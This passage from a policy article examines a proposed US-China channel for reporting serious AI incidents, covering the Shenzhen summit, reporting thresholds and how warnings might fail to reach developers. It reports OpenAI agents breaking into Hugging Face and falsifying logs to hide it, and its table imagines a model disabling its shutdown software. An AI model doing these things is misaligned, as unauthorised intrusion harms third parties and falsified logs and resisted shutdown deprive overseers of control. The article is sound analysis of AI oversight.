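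The texts also have the same gaps. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the line on each side.

The Chinese side seems to have had similar questions. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a Chinese state media account that cites a person involved in the negotiations. According to that person, the two sides planned to discuss in November how to grade AI risks and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would also try to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a party that fails to report one. If the Chinese government answered these questions in public,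 American developers would learn what Chinese companies had to watch for, though not whether the companies agreed.

### Shenzhen and the session due in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted the two countries to use the next round to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Pre-release testing is closer to what developers need to know about each other than anything the governments had announced before.

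Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They talked for about an hour, and their opening remarks covered Iran, farm exports and their friendship, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their governments gave different accounts of the discussion about AI.

Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), wrote that Xi had urged the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI and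 ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's request covers all AI, but the quotation does not show whether Trump agreed to it.

Trump's own account is less clear. He said at a press conference that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's Polish report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the summit itself he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A developer in either country would struggle to tell from these remarks whether it faced any new limits.

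The separate AI dialogue was supposed to follow. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade talks. Officials had discussed the agenda and participants in several rounds. A caption in the law scholar Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the dialogue as due that month, so the presidents' meeting had evidently not replaced it.

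By 4 December neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or who attended. The Chinese Commerce Ministry usually announces meetings sooner. It announced the 23 and 24 November meeting of a working group on farm trade the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The lack of an announcement is therefore modest evidence that officials postponed the AI session, but they may have met and decided not to disclose it, since AI incidents are more sensitive than farm products.

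There is no sign that a developer took part in the September session or the preparations for November. The closest an AI company came to taking part was when Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits. Nvidia mainly sells chips to developers, so he could hardly have explained how Anthropic or Google judges its models. He resigned shortly before the Shenzhen meeting because of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation that China's Foreign Ministry called groundless. Other American executives may now be warier of private contact with Chinese counterparts.

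Alexandr Wang, who once bought the advertisement urging America to win the "AI War", is now Meta's chief AI officer. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, he wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA. This was a clearer view of the risk than either government had given, and a Chinese developer could learn more about Meta from the essay than from the summit. But Wang didn't say how likely Meta thought a loss of control was or what it would do differently.

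### How an incident report would travel

The incident channel could still help developers if reports reached them, but information can be lost at every step. For a Chinese developer to learn about an attack like the one on Hugging Face through the channel, the American developer would have to notice it and tell the US government. The US government would have to consider it serious enough to tell the Chinese government, which would then have to tell Chinese developers.

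OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to VOA, the agents had tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Noticing such an incident is even harder for a company that publishes its weights, because it can't see what other people's copies do. For example, if someone in Brazil lost control of agents built on GLM-5.3, Zhipu might learn of it only through news reports.

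Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules cover only part of the problem. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, which has no part in the talks with Beijing. The law is mostly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. China's 2023 rules cover the reporting of illegal content and misuse, and its separate cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. An agent that misbehaves inside a company's own sandbox could fall outside all of these rules.

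The six American companies that signed a White House accord in September have made voluntary promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December. They will also announce a process for monitoring whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. This should help them notice incidents, but the published milestones don't mention reporting incidents to the government.

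Even a company that reports promptly has reason to describe what happened and leave out what it concluded. If its managers had thought such an attack likely and gone ahead anyway, its lawyers would not want that in writing.

The governments haven't said what they would tell each other, and experts disagree about what they should. Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The table shows how each threshold would apply to four cases.

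| Case | Unauthorised access | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven cyberattack accidentally shuts down a hospital | Report | Report |
| Agents break into another AI company during a test | Report | Probably no report |
| A model disables its shutdown software in a laboratory | No report | No report |
| A developer delays a release because a test result worried it | No report | No report |

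Neither threshold covers the last two cases, which would reveal the most about a developer's risk judgment. A government might also choose not to report an incident that qualifies, since a report could show how capable a model is or which flaw it exploited.

The other government would then have to believe the report. Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a convincing report would need technical evidence from the developer, which is what governments and companies most want to protect.

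Neither September text, as reported, says that a government will pass a warning from the other on to its companies. Triolo thinks the channel would last only if the two sides protect sensitive information well. That is probably right, but the need for secrecy also gives Beijing a reason not to tell Moonshot what Washington has said. If the warning described a model's flaw or a method of attack, security officials might also want to study it before anyone else saw it.

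Suppose that a developer notices 80% of its serious incidents and reports 60% of those to its government. That government passes on half of the reports to the other government, which tells its own developers about half of what it receives. Foreign developers would then hear about 12% of the incidents (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). A strict law that raised the reporting rate from 60% to 95% would raise this share only to 19%. These percentages are invented, but they show why domestic reporting laws would not be enough on their own.

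The reports that got through would also contain little about how developers judge risk. A Chinese developer might learn that an American model had escaped from a test, but not whether the model's developer was surprised. A standard form could partly fix this by including a question about what the company did next, which the company could answer without revealing how the attack worked.

### Could a narrow channel grow?

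Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. According to VOA, he believes the United States is ahead but China is near enough to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Chan considers "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

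Events since September mostly support them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On 20 November Bessent said that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only ten days earlier, he had spoken of exchanging testing practices. A Chinese developer could reasonably worry that if it shared test results, the US government would use them as grounds for sanctions.

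Others think the channel could lead to more. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic, but she suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and exercises in which both countries work through the same imaginary accident. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants the countries to exchange methods for evaluating and red-teaming models. She insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept being drawn passively into assessments that the United States designed alone. AI Safety in China notes that such experts don't speak for the Chinese government, but Bessent's speech in November came close to what they had proposed in May.

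Military talks give some reason for hope, because American and Chinese defence officials have kept meeting despite the disputes over chips. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), they discussed crisis communications in Washington in early November, then met in Shanghai on 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters between their forces. But their work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, and ships and aircraft are easier to observe than an AI model in a data centre.

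The two governments could probably exchange testing methods before results. If each explained which dangers it asks companies to test for, developers in each country would learn whether companies in the other have had to consider loss of control. Neither government would have to hand over a model or a score, so the new controls on AI models would interfere less.

Methods alone wouldn't reveal what a company had concluded. Abiri's essay comes closer, because he wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries required developers to record why they considered a model safe enough to release, officials could compare the kinds of reasons given without naming the companies. American officials could then tell their own developers whether Chinese companies were releasing models because they had tested for a danger and judged it small, or because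 nobody had required them to look.
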